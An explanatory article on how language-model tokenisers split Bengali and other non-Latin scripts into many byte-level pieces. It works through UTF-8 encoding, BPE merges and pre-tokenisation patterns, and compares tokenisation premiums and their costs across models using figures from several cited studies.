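# How tokenisation splits non-Latin scripts, and what that does to the reliability of language models

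## How does a tokeniser turn text into tokens?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works with tokens, which are fixed units of text, rather than directly with letters or words. A second program, the tokeniser, converts text into tokens before the model reads it and converts the model's tokens back into text afterwards. A token may be as small as one byte, the unit of computer storage that holds one of 256 values, or as large as a word or more.

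All languages go through this conversion, but some need far more tokens per word than others. Most English words become one or two tokens. A Bengali word averages nearly eight under the tokeniser of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, according to *Script Fragmentation and Format* (Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues, 2025). Many of those tokens hold only part of a character. Text in Kannada, Burmese and many other non-Latin scripts is split in a similar way. Researchers have linked such splitting to higher costs, broken characters, endless repetition, wrong answers and weaker safety behaviour, though the evidence is much stronger for some of these links than for others.

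### One token at a time

A tokeniser has a vocabulary, which is a numbered list of every token it can produce. The list for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 entries, according to a lecture text on Solve It. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each entry comes next. The surrounding software picks an entry, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 130 tokens therefore takes 130 rounds. Each token also counts towards the limit on how much text the model can take into account, which was 1,024 tokens in GPT-2.

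Before training a model, developers run an algorithm over a sample of text to produce a fixed vocabulary. During training, the model learns a set of numbers for each entry. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, criticise this separation because the way the text is cut cannot adapt to what the model learns. They add that many developers reuse a tokeniser from an earlier project instead of building a new one. Either way, the vocabulary normally stays with the model for as long as anyone uses it, even if it suits English and little else.

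### From a written character to bytes

A reader sees the Bengali word for moon, চন্দ্র (*chandra*), as two characters, চ and ন্দ্র, but a computer stores it as a longer sequence.

Unicode, the international standard for text, gives a number called a code point to each letter, vowel sign, joining sign or other element of writing. It has about 150,000 of these characters and room for 1.1 million, according to teaching notes from UNC Charlotte. Code points are usually written as "U+" followed by the number in hexadecimal (base sixteen, with the digits 0 to 9 and A to F). *Chandra* has six code points. Two of them are the virama, a sign that removes the vowel a Bengali consonant otherwise carries and joins the consonant to the next one.

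| Sign | Name | Code point | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| চ | ca | U+099A | E0 A6 9A |
| ন | na | U+09A8 | E0 A6 A8 |
| ্ | virama | U+09CD | E0 A7 8D |
| দ | da | U+09A6 | E0 A6 A6 |
| ্ | virama | U+09CD | E0 A7 8D |
| র | ra | U+09B0 | E0 A6 B0 |

The last five rows make up ন্দ্র (*ndra*), which Bhowmik and colleagues use as their example of one written character with five code points. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, calls such a unit a grapheme cluster, or "user-perceived character".

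Unicode 15.1 changed what counts as one cluster, so older software can divide the same text differently. Before that version, a cluster always ended after a virama. On a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, Andj gave the example of ক্ষী, which used to be two clusters and is now one. Similarly, *chandra* used to have four clusters (চ, ন্, দ্ and র) and now has two. The change covers Bengali, Devanagari, Gujarati, Oriya, Telugu and Malayalam, but other scripts still have the problem, as r12a (2025) noted on the same list. Readers' perception doesn't settle what counts as one cluster either, because people who use Brahmic scripts, the South and Southeast Asian family that includes Bengali, perceive the single consonants and vowel marks as well as the syllable they form, according to a Unicode Consortium document on grapheme expectations.

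UTF-8 is the standard way to convert code points, which are numbers, into the bytes that a file stores. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 98.5% of websites used it in 2025. UTF-8 encodes each code point as one to four bytes. The opening bits of the first byte give the length: 0 for one byte, 110 for two, 1110 for three and 11110 for four. Every later byte begins with the bits 10. The remaining bits hold the code point's number.

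The letter চ has the code point 099A, which is 0000 1001 1001 1010 in binary. A three-byte code holds four of these bits in the first byte and six in each of the other two, so they divide into 0000, 100110 and 011010. Adding the fixed opening bits to each byte gives 11100000, 10100110 and 10011010, or E0 A6 9A in hexadecimal.

*Beyond Perplexity* (Moon, Oba and colleagues, 2026) explains that code points from U+0800 to U+FFFF take three bytes each. The whole Bengali block lies in that range. English letters have lower numbers and take one byte each, so the word "moon" takes 4 bytes and its Bengali equivalent, চন্দ্র, takes 18. The table also shows that the first two bytes of a Bengali code point are always E0 A6 or E0 A7, so the last byte is needed to tell one letter from another.

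### Building a vocabulary by merging

Most current tokenisers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE). Sennrich, Haddow and Birch introduced it for language processing in 2016 and GPT-2 made it popular, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. BPE starts with very small units and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often.

Another set of University of Washington slides describes how BPE builds its vocabulary. The program first cuts the training text into chunks, a step called pre-tokenisation. In the simplest case, it cuts before each space or punctuation mark. Ordinary BPE cannot merge across the borders of these chunks. The program then splits each chunk into characters and adds every distinct character to the vocabulary. Next, it counts all adjacent pairs, makes the most frequent pair a new token and replaces that pair with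 the token throughout the text. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose.

A toy corpus in slides from the University of Maryland has five distinct words: "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u.

| Round | Pairs and their counts | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u+g 20, p+u 17, u+n 16, h+u 15, g+s 5, b+u 4 | ug |
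| 2 | u+n 16, h+ug 15, p+u 12, p+ug 5, ug+s 5, b+u 4 | un |
| 3 | h+ug 15, p+un 12, p+ug 5, ug+s 5, b+un 4 | hug |

The pair u+g occurs 20 times, in "hug" (10), "pug" (5) and "hugs" (5). Each merge changes the counts for later rounds. In round 1, p+u is second with 17, but five of those cases are in "pug", where the first merge joins the u to the g, so p+u drops to 12. The second merge joins the u and n in "pun", which removes the remaining 12 cases, so "pu" never becomes a token. Three rounds give a vocabulary of ten entries and shorten the corpus from 113 tokens to 62.

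To encode new text, the tokeniser splits it in the same way and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Hugs" becomes "hug" and "s". "Bug" was not in the corpus, but the first merge still applies to it, giving "b" and "ug". The merges are based only on frequency, not on grammar or a dictionary. In an example from Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, "undoubtedly" is a single token despite its length, while "bestest" is split into pieces.

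One alternative to BPE, WordPiece, also merges pairs but chooses them by a likelihood score. Another, Unigram, starts with a large vocabulary and removes the pieces that contribute least. Alqahtani and colleagues note that all three methods rely on frequency statistics and capture rare words and low-resource languages poorly.

### When the vocabulary lacks a character

The toy tokeniser cannot encode "mug" because no word in its corpus had an m. Real tokenisers have the same problem with rare Chinese characters, emoji or whole scripts that barely appeared in their corpus, and designers have dealt with it in different ways.

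The oldest method is an unknown-token marker, a single entry that stands for any character missing from the vocabulary. If m and r are missing, "mug" and "rug" both become the marker followed by "ug", so the model receives the same tokens for both words. It also cannot write an m or an r. Adding more characters to the starting vocabulary would help, but they take up space. According to a comment in GPT-2's code, which Cerebras reproduces in its documentation, decent coverage of a large dataset requires around 5,000 characters, a sizeable part of a typical vocabulary of 32,000.

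Byte fallback keeps the information by spelling out any character missing from the vocabulary as its UTF-8 bytes. The vocabulary consists of whole characters and longer pieces, plus 256 reserve tokens, one for each possible byte. Moon and colleagues, who trained a small model with a vocabulary of 8,000, give the example of the Chinese character 中, which becomes three tokens for the bytes E4, B8 and AD. Firestone and colleagues found that the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 3 spells one letter of an Old Church Slavonic word for "many-eyed" in three bytes and keeps the other characters whole. That letter is known from a single fifteenth-century manuscript. A tokeniser of this kind with no Bengali in its vocabulary would need 18 tokens for *chandra*.

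Byte-level BPE, which OpenAI used for GPT-2, starts from the 256 possible byte values instead of characters and merges those. Every text is a string of bytes, so no input is unknown and no information is lost, but scripts that the merges cover poorly need more tokens. Byte fallback either keeps a Bengali letter whole or splits it into three single-byte tokens, whereas a byte-level BPE token can begin or end anywhere inside a letter.

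Firestone and colleagues sorted the main model families by these designs. OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Alibaba's Qwen and Llama 3 use byte-level tokenisers. Llama 1 and 2, the Mistral and Mixtral models they examined, and Gemma 1 to 3 use byte fallback. None of the families they list relies on an unknown-token marker. But both byte-level tokenisers and byte fallback allow a model to write bytes that don't form a valid character.

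### The same algorithm on Bengali bytes

Byte-level BPE treats Bengali exactly as the toy tokeniser treated "hug" and "pun", except that the starting units are now thirds of a code point. Suppose that the training text has three words:

| Word | Meaning | Occurrences | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| না | no | 6 | E0 A6 A8 E0 A6 BE |
| নদী | river | 3 | E0 A6 A8 E0 A6 A6 E0 A7 80 |
| দিন | day | 2 | E0 A6 A6 E0 A6 BF E0 A6 A8 |

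The most common pair is E0 A6, which occurs 24 times. The next most common, A6 A8, occurs 11 times. So the first new token is E0 A6, the first two of a letter's three bytes. It is an incomplete token, meaning its bytes do not form whole characters and no program can display it by itself.

In the next round, the most frequent pair is E0 A6 followed by A8, with 11 occurrences, and merging it produces a complete letter, ন. The most frequent pair is then ন followed by E0 A6, with 9 occurrences against 6 for the next most frequent pair. Merging it produces the token E0 A6 A8 E0 A6, which contains one whole letter and the first two bytes of the next character. So না, the most common word in this corpus, becomes that token plus the single byte BE, which splits the vowel sign across two tokens.

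*Chandra* was not in the training text. With these three merges it comes out as 13 tokens:

E0 A6 / 9A / E0 A6 A8 / E0 / A7 / 8D / E0 A6 / A6 / E0 / A7 / 8D / E0 A6 / B0

Only one token, E0 A6 A8 (the letter ন), can be displayed on its own. The other twelve don't form complete characters. If the tokeniser had learned more merges from Bengali text, it would split the word into fewer tokens, in principle just one. With no Bengali merges, it would leave all 18 bytes separate.

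A real vocabulary shows the same pattern. Firestone and colleagues ran the opening word of the *Rigveda*, अग्निमीळे, through one of OpenAI's byte-level vocabularies. The word is Sanskrit in Devanagari script, with nine code points and 27 bytes, and it became twelve tokens, ten of them incomplete. One was E0 A5 8D E0 A4, a whole virama followed by the first two bytes of the next letter, which resembles the third merge in the toy example. For contrast, they used the Qwen3 tokeniser to encode two Serbian words in Cyrillic script, whose letters take two bytes each, and no character was split. Incomplete tokens are also common in Bengali. Under three of the four vocabularies that Bhowmik and colleagues measured, the average Bengali token was shorter than one code point.

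### Why printouts show "à¦"

Common software is likely to display the tokens of a Bengali sentence as strings such as "à¦" or "à§į". Each character in these strings is a label for one byte, although the strings look like damaged text or accented Latin letters that have replaced the Bengali.

The labels come from GPT-2, whose vocabulary had to be stored in an ordinary text file. Many byte values have no visible form in such a file. Some are control codes, one is the space, and a stray piece of a Bengali letter is not valid UTF-8. OpenAI's programmers therefore gave each of the 256 bytes a different printable character. Their code, which Firestone and colleagues reproduce, maps 188 bytes to the character with the same number, so E0 appears as "à", A6 as "¦" and A7 as "§". The other 68 receive characters from U+0100 onwards. The space becomes "Ġ", which is why that letter is so common in printouts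 of English tokens, and the byte 9A becomes "ļ".

With this key, চন্দ্র reads "à¦ļà¦¨à§įà¦¦à§įà¦°", eighteen characters for eighteen bytes, and can be converted back exactly. The string "à¦" is the byte pair E0 A6, which emerged first in the toy example. The model receives only the tokens' numbers in the vocabulary, not these labels. If decoding the full list of tokens returns the Bengali sentence, nothing was wrong. However, "à¦" in the decoded text of a model's answer would be a real error.

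Researchers have misread this convention too. Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, examined the Llama 3.2 tokeniser because the model did badly in their tests. They saw the Arabic letter س displayed as "Ø³" and thought it had been misread as Latin-1, an old encoding for Western European languages. They suggested a "high bias toward Latin script in pretraining data" as a possible cause.

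That reading is mistaken. The two bytes of س are D8 and B3, and "Ø" and "³" are their labels. The key that assigns labels to bytes is fixed in the code, so a tokeniser trained only on Arabic would print the same thing. Their printout also contains "Ĭ", which is not in Latin-1. They acknowledge that decoding can restore the Arabic text, and they are right that byte-level tokenisers can split non-Latin characters. But here "Ø³" is one complete letter in one token, so the printout makes the splitting look worse than it is. The mistake does not affect their comparisons of token counts between languages, because a count does not depend on how the software prints each token.

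## Why are Bengali and other non-Latin scripts cut into more pieces than English?

The number of tokens in a text equals its length in bytes divided by the average number of bytes per token. Bengali takes more bytes than English to express the same content, mainly because of its script and how it is encoded, and most tokenisers cover fewer bytes per token in Bengali than in English.

Bhowmik and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to translate eight English benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into Bengali, then counted the tokens in both versions of each prompt. The ten models in their study share only four vocabularies. Mistral AI uses one of these, Tekken, for Mistral Small, but its older Mistral 7B has a different vocabulary. The vocabulary size given here for Qwen 2 comes from Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, an independent version of OpenAI's tokeniser software.

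| Vocabulary | Entries | Tokens per Bengali prompt | Tokens per English prompt | Ratio | Tokens per Bengali word | Bytes per Bengali token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 128k | 811 | 146 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 2 | 152k | 710 | 147 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 32k | 747 | 162 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Tekken | 131k | 408 | 149 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

English prompts need nearly the same number of tokens under all four vocabularies, so the ratios differ almost entirely because of Bengali. The Llama 3 and Tekken vocabularies are close in size, yet Llama 3 needs twice as many tokens for the same Bengali text. English tokens average 4.4 to 4.9 bytes, or four to five letters. A single Bengali code point takes three bytes, and only Tekken's Bengali tokens average more than that.

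The tokenisation premium is the product of two ratios:

premium = (Bengali bytes ÷ English bytes) × (bytes per English token ÷ bytes per Bengali token)

Bhowmik and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of both ratios. Multiplying tokens by bytes per token gives about 1,800 bytes for the average Bengali prompt and about 700 for the English one, so the Bengali prompt has about 2.6 times as many bytes. Under Llama 3, the average English token also covers about 2.1 times as many bytes as the average Bengali token, and multiplying the two ratios gives the premium of 5.5. Under Tekken, tokens cover about the same number of bytes in both languages, so nearly all of its premium of 2.7 comes from the extra bytes.

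### Three bytes per letter

A Bengali letter takes three times as many bytes as an English one. The ratio for whole texts is a little below three, partly because a space takes one byte in both languages and partly because a translation rarely has the same number of characters as the original. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls this whole-text ratio the byte premium and cites values of 3.51 for Burmese and 3.94 for Shan, a language of Myanmar written in a related script.

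A tokeniser with no merges would have a tokenisation premium equal to the byte premium, so Bengali would need about 2.6 times as many tokens as English. Llama 3's merges shorten English text almost fivefold but Bengali text only about twofold, which raises the premium from 2.6 to 5.5.

More bytes also require more merging. Turning the four bytes of "moon" into one token takes three merges, while the 18 bytes of চন্দ্র need 17, although other words can share many of these merges. Arnett and colleagues therefore expected languages with high byte premiums to do worse under BPE. They gave each language training text in proportion to its byte premium and found no effect on token counts. But the vocabularies stayed the same size, so the extra text provided no extra merges.

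### A small share of the text and of the vocabulary

BPE merges by frequency, so a script that is rare in the training text gets few merges. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) reports that Bengali makes up less than 0.5% of web content and English about 49.5%. A particular tokeniser's training text may have a different mix, but the web is the main source of such text.

Suppose a training text contains 99 English words for every Bengali word. A word that makes up 1% of the Bengali then occurs about as often as a word that makes up 0.01% of the English, so common Bengali words compete with rare English ones for the limited number of entries in the tokeniser's vocabulary.

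In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) counted the distinct characters covered by ten vocabularies. GPT-2's vocabulary covers about 195 characters that take three bytes, across all the world's scripts. The vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 covers about 1,056, and GPT-4o's covers about 4,561. These counts are estimates because some entries in OpenAI's vocabularies contain only part of a character.

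A larger vocabulary can include more Bengali, but its developers may use the extra entries for something else. Churchill and Skiena also measured premiums on 997 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 written languages. Their vocabulary sizes can differ slightly from the published ones because they standardised the entries first.

| Tokeniser | Entries | Bengali premium |
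|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50k | 9.70 |
| Claude 2.1 | 64k | 8.43 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100k | 5.89 |
| Llama 3 | 127k | 5.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 33k | 5.01 |
| GPT-4o | 200k | 1.72 |
| M2M-100 | 128k | 1.57 |

Mistral 7B has the smallest vocabulary in the table but a lower premium than Llama 3. M2M-100, a translation model that Meta built for 100 languages, has a vocabulary almost the same size as Llama 3's and about a quarter of the premium. Some of that difference may arise because a vocabulary with more entries for other languages has fewer for English, so English text is split into more tokens, which lowers the premium.

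A low premium can also be misleading. Churchill and Skiena report only 1.39 for T5, an older Google model, but they count just ten three-byte characters in its vocabulary, too few to write Bengali. The low figure probably means that T5 replaces stretches of Bengali with its unknown-token marker, which loses the text instead of compressing it.

Comparing Llama 3 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tests the effect of vocabulary entries more directly. Meta based Llama 3's vocabulary on the one used by those models, according to Churchill and Skiena, and it has about 27,000 more entries. The premium for Hindi fell from 4.83 to 2.56, but Bengali's barely changed, from 5.89 to 5.85, and Telugu's stayed at 8.44. All three languages use three bytes per letter and write vowel signs and viramas in a similar way. The two tokenisers also use the same pre-tokenisation pattern, according to Docs.rs. The most likely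 explanation is that the new entries included many useful pieces of Hindi and very few of Bengali or Telugu.

### Where pre-tokenisation cuts a word

In many tokenisers, pre-tokenisation splits Bengali words before BPE runs. BPE cannot merge pieces across those splits, so even a vocabulary with plenty of room for Bengali may not be able to store whole Bengali words.

The problem starts with Unicode, which classifies Bengali consonants as letters but vowel signs and the virama as marks. Developers write pre-tokenisation rules as regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns in which `\p{L}` stands for any letter and `\p{M}` for any mark. Ordinary English text has almost no marks, so a pattern that leaves out `\p{M}` works well for English.

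A code file from OpenAI contains the patterns that three generations of its tokenisers use to split text. GPT-2's pattern puts letters, digits and other visible characters into separate chunks. Vowel signs and viramas count as other characters, along with commas and brackets, so the pattern separates them from the letters on both sides.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the next pattern, cl100k. It lets a single character that isn't a letter, digit or line break join the front of a run of letters. In English this character is usually the space before a word, but in Bengali it can also be a vowel sign or virama, which the pattern cuts off from the letter before it and attaches to the letter after it.

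The o200k pattern, used for GPT-4o, includes marks as well as letters, so a Bengali word stays in one chunk. In a comment in the same file, a programmer writes that it should be possible to "allocate tokens more efficiently across languages".

According to Docs.rs, Llama 3 uses the cl100k pattern. Qwen 2's pattern differs from it only in how it groups digits. Tekken's original pattern, which is quoted in the code of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on personal computers, includes marks in the same way as o200k. The Keras documentation for *MistralTekkenTokenizer* confirms that Tekken's pattern is different from those of GPT-2 and Llama 3.

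Applying these rules to চন্দ্র gives the following chunks:

| Pattern | Are marks cut off from letters? | Chunks of চন্দ্র | Fewest possible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes, on both sides | চন / ্ / দ / ্ / র | 5 |
| cl100k, Llama 3, Qwen 2 | Yes, from the letter before | চন / ্দ / ্র | 3 |
| o200k, Tekken | No | চন্দ্র | 1 |

Each chunk needs at least one token. "Moon" is one chunk under every pattern, but GPT-2's pattern splits চন্দ্র into five, so a tokeniser with that pattern would need at least five tokens for the word even if its developers had trained it only on Bengali.

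Both GPT-2's pattern and cl100k separate the vowel sign in না ("no") from its consonant. If the word ends a sentence, the vowel sign shares a chunk with the danda (।), the Bengali full stop, because neither character is classed as a letter or digit. BPE could then merge the vowel sign with the full stop but never with the consonant.

Other scripts have the same problem. Arnett and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Velayuthan and Sarveswaran, who found that many common pre-tokenisers split Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala text into pieces smaller than a written character.

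These borders do not fully explain Llama 3's Bengali count. They fall only between code points, so they cannot by themselves produce tokens shorter than a letter. An average of 2.2 bytes per token means that the vocabulary also lacks the merges to join the bytes of many letters. At that rate, the 18 bytes of চন্দ্র would take about eight tokens, while the pattern requires only three. At Tekken's average rate, the word would take about four tokens, which Llama 3's pattern would also allow.

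Bhowmik and colleagues attribute Tekken's lower count solely to merges that suit Bengali, but Tekken also has a more suitable pattern, and their comparison cannot separate the two effects. The pattern itself helps determine which merges a tokeniser can learn. Still, Hindi's premium fell while the pattern stayed the same, which shows that better merges alone can make a large difference.

The Tekken figure of 4.0 tokens per word may also be too high. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* describes a tokeniser file for Mistral Small 3.1 that contained a pattern of the cl100k type and did not match the company's own software. Bhowmik and colleagues tested an earlier version of Mistral Small. If that version's file had the same fault, the true count would probably be lower.

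### Long words and spaces

The same content also takes different numbers of words in different languages. Bengali attaches endings to nouns, so "of the river" is one word, নদীর, and "in the river" is another, নদীতে. Each form is rarer than the plain noun নদী, so it is less likely to have its own token. In English, "of", "in" and "the" are separate words, and each is common enough to have its own token.

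Long words tend to break into more pieces, but short words can also raise the token count. Most pre-tokenisers cut text at every space, and each resulting chunk needs at least one token. A language that uses more spaces for the same content therefore has a higher minimum number of tokens.

This also makes tokens per word an imperfect way to compare languages. Eastern Canadian Inuktitut, an example from Arnett and colleagues, has a single word for "They wanted to catch a walrus". We could learn little about the tokeniser from a high token count for that word. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. Arnett and colleagues therefore counted all the tokens in translations of the same text, so they didn't have to decide what a word is.

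### The same training for 97 languages

Commercial tokenisers differ in training text, vocabulary size and pre-tokenisation, so it is hard to tell from them why some scripts are cut into more pieces. Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenisers, each on one of 97 languages, including Bengali, Kannada and Burmese. In the main experiments, every language had 300 megabytes of text and the same range of vocabulary sizes, from 16,384 to 114,688 entries. The researchers used both BPE and Unigram, then extended the BPE range to run from 8,192 to 262,144 entries. They measured every tokeniser on FLORES-200.

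Token counts still varied widely between languages under both algorithms when the languages had equal shares of the training text, which suggests that a small share is not the only cause of the differences. BPE had lower counts overall and a slightly narrower spread.

The researchers then looked for features that predicted the counts of BPE tokenisers with 65,536 entries. The figures below are R² values, which give the share of the variation between languages that a feature statistically accounts for.

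| Feature | R² |
|---|---|
| Similarity between training text and test text | 0.239 |
| Average token length | 0.168 |
| Proportion of spaces | 0.157 |
| All three together | 0.297 |

The three features together left about 70% of the variation unexplained. Token length also nearly restates the result, since splitting a text into longer tokens produces fewer of them. Only the length of the tokens that occurred in the test text predicted the counts, not the average length of all vocabulary entries. The paper's table nevertheless labels the 0.168 figure as the vocabulary average.

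Similarity was the strongest predictor, but token counts barely changed when the researchers tried to alter it. They chose seven languages that had the highest token counts at one or more vocabulary sizes: Burmese, Cebuano, Japanese, Khmer, Luxembourgish, Maltese and Mandarin Chinese. For each, they retrained the tokeniser on text with a matching English translation, and trained an English tokeniser on that translation. Average token counts changed by only about 1%.

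That is weaker evidence that similarity doesn't matter than it seems, because the new training texts were not significantly more similar to the test text than the old ones. The similarity measure, which counts tokens that occur in both texts, may also partly reflect how varied the tokens are. The experiment rules out a large benefit from this kind of parallel text, but similarity may still matter.

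Giving every language a larger vocabulary lowered token counts but did not significantly reduce the differences between languages. Choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language did reduce them, as did allowing merges across spaces. Both findings are relevant to the design of new tokenisers, and they confirm that vocabulary size and pre-tokenisation affect languages unequally. After these changes, bytes per character and the relative length of the translations still significantly affected token counts.

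### How much of the cost comes from the script

Script alone does not explain the differences. Cebuano, Luxembourgish and Maltese, all on the list of seven languages, use the Latin alphabet, yet with equal training they were among the worst cases at some vocabulary sizes. In commercial tokenisers, small languages in Latin script often do much better because they can reuse pieces learned from English and other large languages, whereas Bengali shares its script with few others and depends mostly on merges learned from Bengali text.

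Bhowmik and colleagues conclude that tokeniser design, rather than the script, determines how many tokens Bengali needs. Their data support this for the difference between tokenisers, since Llama 3 needs twice as many tokens as Tekken for the same script. But tokeniser design does not fully explain the gap with English. Tekken's Bengali tokens are about as long in bytes as its English ones, yet Bengali still needs 2.7 times as many tokens. Most of this remaining gap comes from the script's three-byte encoding, and a smaller part comes from differences in the length of the translations.

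The remainder can also be reduced. GPT-4o's premium of 1.72 is well below the byte ratio of about 2.6. If that ratio also roughly holds for the FLORES sentences, GPT-4o's average Bengali token contains about one and a half times as many bytes as its average English token. Bengali starts as a longer sequence in UTF-8, but a tokeniser can make up much of the difference if it has enough Bengali merges and a pattern that lets them form.

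## How large is the difference, and what does it cost users?

Published estimates of how many tokens Bengali needs relative to English range from 1.1 times to almost 10 times. Most of that range comes from real differences between tokenisers, but some of it depends on the measure. Four measures are common:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fertility | tokens ÷ words separated by spaces |
| Tokenisation premium | tokens in one language ÷ tokens in English for the same content |
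| Bytes per token | UTF-8 bytes ÷ tokens |
| Fallback rate | tokens that are single bytes or unknown-token markers ÷ all tokens |

The premium matters most to users, because providers charge by the token and set length limits in tokens. Bytes per token is useful for comparing tokenisers on one language, but it can mislead in comparisons between scripts, because three bytes can encode the word "the" or a single Bengali letter.

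### Tokens per word and tokens per text

Fertility and the premium can differ widely for the same text. The Bengali word নদীর means "of the river". If a tokeniser splits it into three tokens and each of the English words is one token, fertility is 3 for Bengali and 1 for English. The premium is 1, because both versions use three tokens.

The number of words accounts for the difference:

premium = (fertility in the language ÷ fertility in English) × (words in the language ÷ words in English)

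The same relation holds in real data. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted tokens in 13,732 Hinglish social media posts and their English translations. Hinglish is Hindi typed in Latin letters, often mixed with English. GPT-4o's tokeniser averaged 1.61 tokens per Hinglish word and 1.36 per English word, a fertility ratio of 1.18. The Hinglish posts also had 8% more words, which raises the premium to 1.28. The fertility ratio therefore understates the premium here, whereas for Bengali it usually overstates it, as in the river example.

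Languages written without spaces between words give the most extreme results. Chiu reports in *TokLens* that GPT-2's tokeniser produces 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, but that number depends heavily on what counts as a Japanese word. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) instead compared translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Japanese needed at most 2.6 times as many tokens as English under six other tokenisers.

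The premium also falls when a tokeniser encodes English inefficiently, which may have helped M2M-100. Arimbur and colleagues report Bengali premiums of 1.11 for Sarvam-1 and 1.21 for Sarvam-30B, two models from the Indian company Sarvam AI. However, Sarvam-1 needs 17% more tokens than GPT-4o for the same English text. Dividing both Bengali counts by GPT-4o's English count instead gives about 1.30 for Sarvam-1 and 1.22 for Sarvam-30B, so Sarvam-30B uses fewer tokens for the same Bengali text.

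The same problem affects price comparisons between companies. Anthropic doesn't publish the tokeniser for its current Claude models, but it offers a token-counting service. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) used this service on a set of English news articles and got 84,000 tokens, while the other tokenisers he tested gave 52,000 to 54,000. A company that charges less per token can therefore charge more for the same document.

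### Why Bengali costs 1.56 times as much in one audit and over five times in another

Serval credits Petrov and colleagues with naming the tokenisation premium in 2023, when they found values of up to 15. In the same year, Ahia and colleagues linked it to unequal prices and poorer results on commercial models. Three audits from 2026 give newer figures for Bengali, each based on a different kind of text:

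| Text | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python tutoring | 1.56 | – | 4.44 | 4.50 | – |
| Universal Declaration | 1.69 | 2.09 | 5.38 | 5.32 | 6.11 |
| FLORES-200 | 1.72 | 2.03 | – | 5.04 | 5.90 |

The tutoring figures come from Roy, Roy and Patel's *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), the Universal Declaration figures from Câmara, and the FLORES-200 figures from Arimbur and colleagues. Câmara runs a company that develops language models, and Arimbur and colleagues have built their own tokeniser, but all three audits measured public tokenisers that anyone can check.

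The gap between 1.56 and "over five" comes almost entirely from the choice of tokeniser. Under GPT-4o's tokeniser, the premium stays between 1.56 and 1.72 whatever the text. Switching to GPT-4's older tokeniser raises it to about six.

The tutoring figure is the lowest because of the text it was measured on. Roy and colleagues translated 120 pieces of beginner programming help into Bengali and kept names such as "TypeError" in English, as Bengali teachers do. Those names take about the same number of tokens in both versions, which pulls the premium towards 1. When the researchers looked only at the 62 items in which at least three quarters of the letters were Bengali, the premium for explanations of one to three sentences rose from 1.55 to 1.79, close to the FLORES-200 figure.

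They also averaged differently, calculating a ratio for each item and taking the mean, while the other two audits divided the total tokens in each language by the total in English. Suppose one phrase has 4 tokens in English and 12 in Bengali, and a longer passage has 40 and 60. The mean of the two ratios (3.0 and 1.5) is 2.25, but dividing the totals (72 by 44) gives 1.64. The results differ because a mean of ratios gives every item equal weight, whether it is an error message or a page of tutoring.

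Small differences between audits mean little, because the choice of translation alone can shift the result by several per cent. Câmara compared two Brazilian Portuguese translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights under one tokeniser and got premiums of 1.22 and 1.15.

Bhowmik and colleagues reported a Bengali premium of 2.7 for Tekken, but Arimbur and colleagues found 1.95 for Mistral-Nemo, which uses the same tokeniser according to Serval. For Qwen, Bhowmik and colleagues' figure was slightly lower, so their choice of text probably didn't inflate the Tekken result. This strengthens the suspicion that they used a tokeniser file with the faulty pre-tokenisation pattern.

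Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can have lower Bengali premiums than commercial ones. DeepSeek-V3 is open-weight and has a premium of about two, so someone who wants to run a Bengali tutor offline doesn't have to accept a premium of 4.5. GPT-4's commercial tokeniser does worse than either of the open ones that Roy and colleagues tested. Their conclusion that commercial providers have invested more in multilingual vocabularies than the makers of open-weight models fits the three tokenisers they tested, but not DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.

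### Other languages

In Arimbur and colleagues' audit, the premium for Kannada fell from 8.87 with GPT-4's tokeniser to 1.98 with GPT-4o's, much like Bengali's. Odia's premium is still 5.01 with GPT-4o's tokeniser. The premium for Santali, a language of eastern India written in the Ol Chiki script, rose from 12.76 to 13.72, although the vocabulary doubled. Sarvam-30B's tokeniser uses only 1.43 times as many tokens for Odia as for English, and 1.81 times for Santali, so the scripts themselves don't force such high counts.

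Serval found a similar spread for languages outside India among tokenisers in use in 2026. Khmer needed 2.43 times as many tokens as English with the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 3, but 14.32 times as many with Tekken. The median of the 124 translations he tested needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokeniser.

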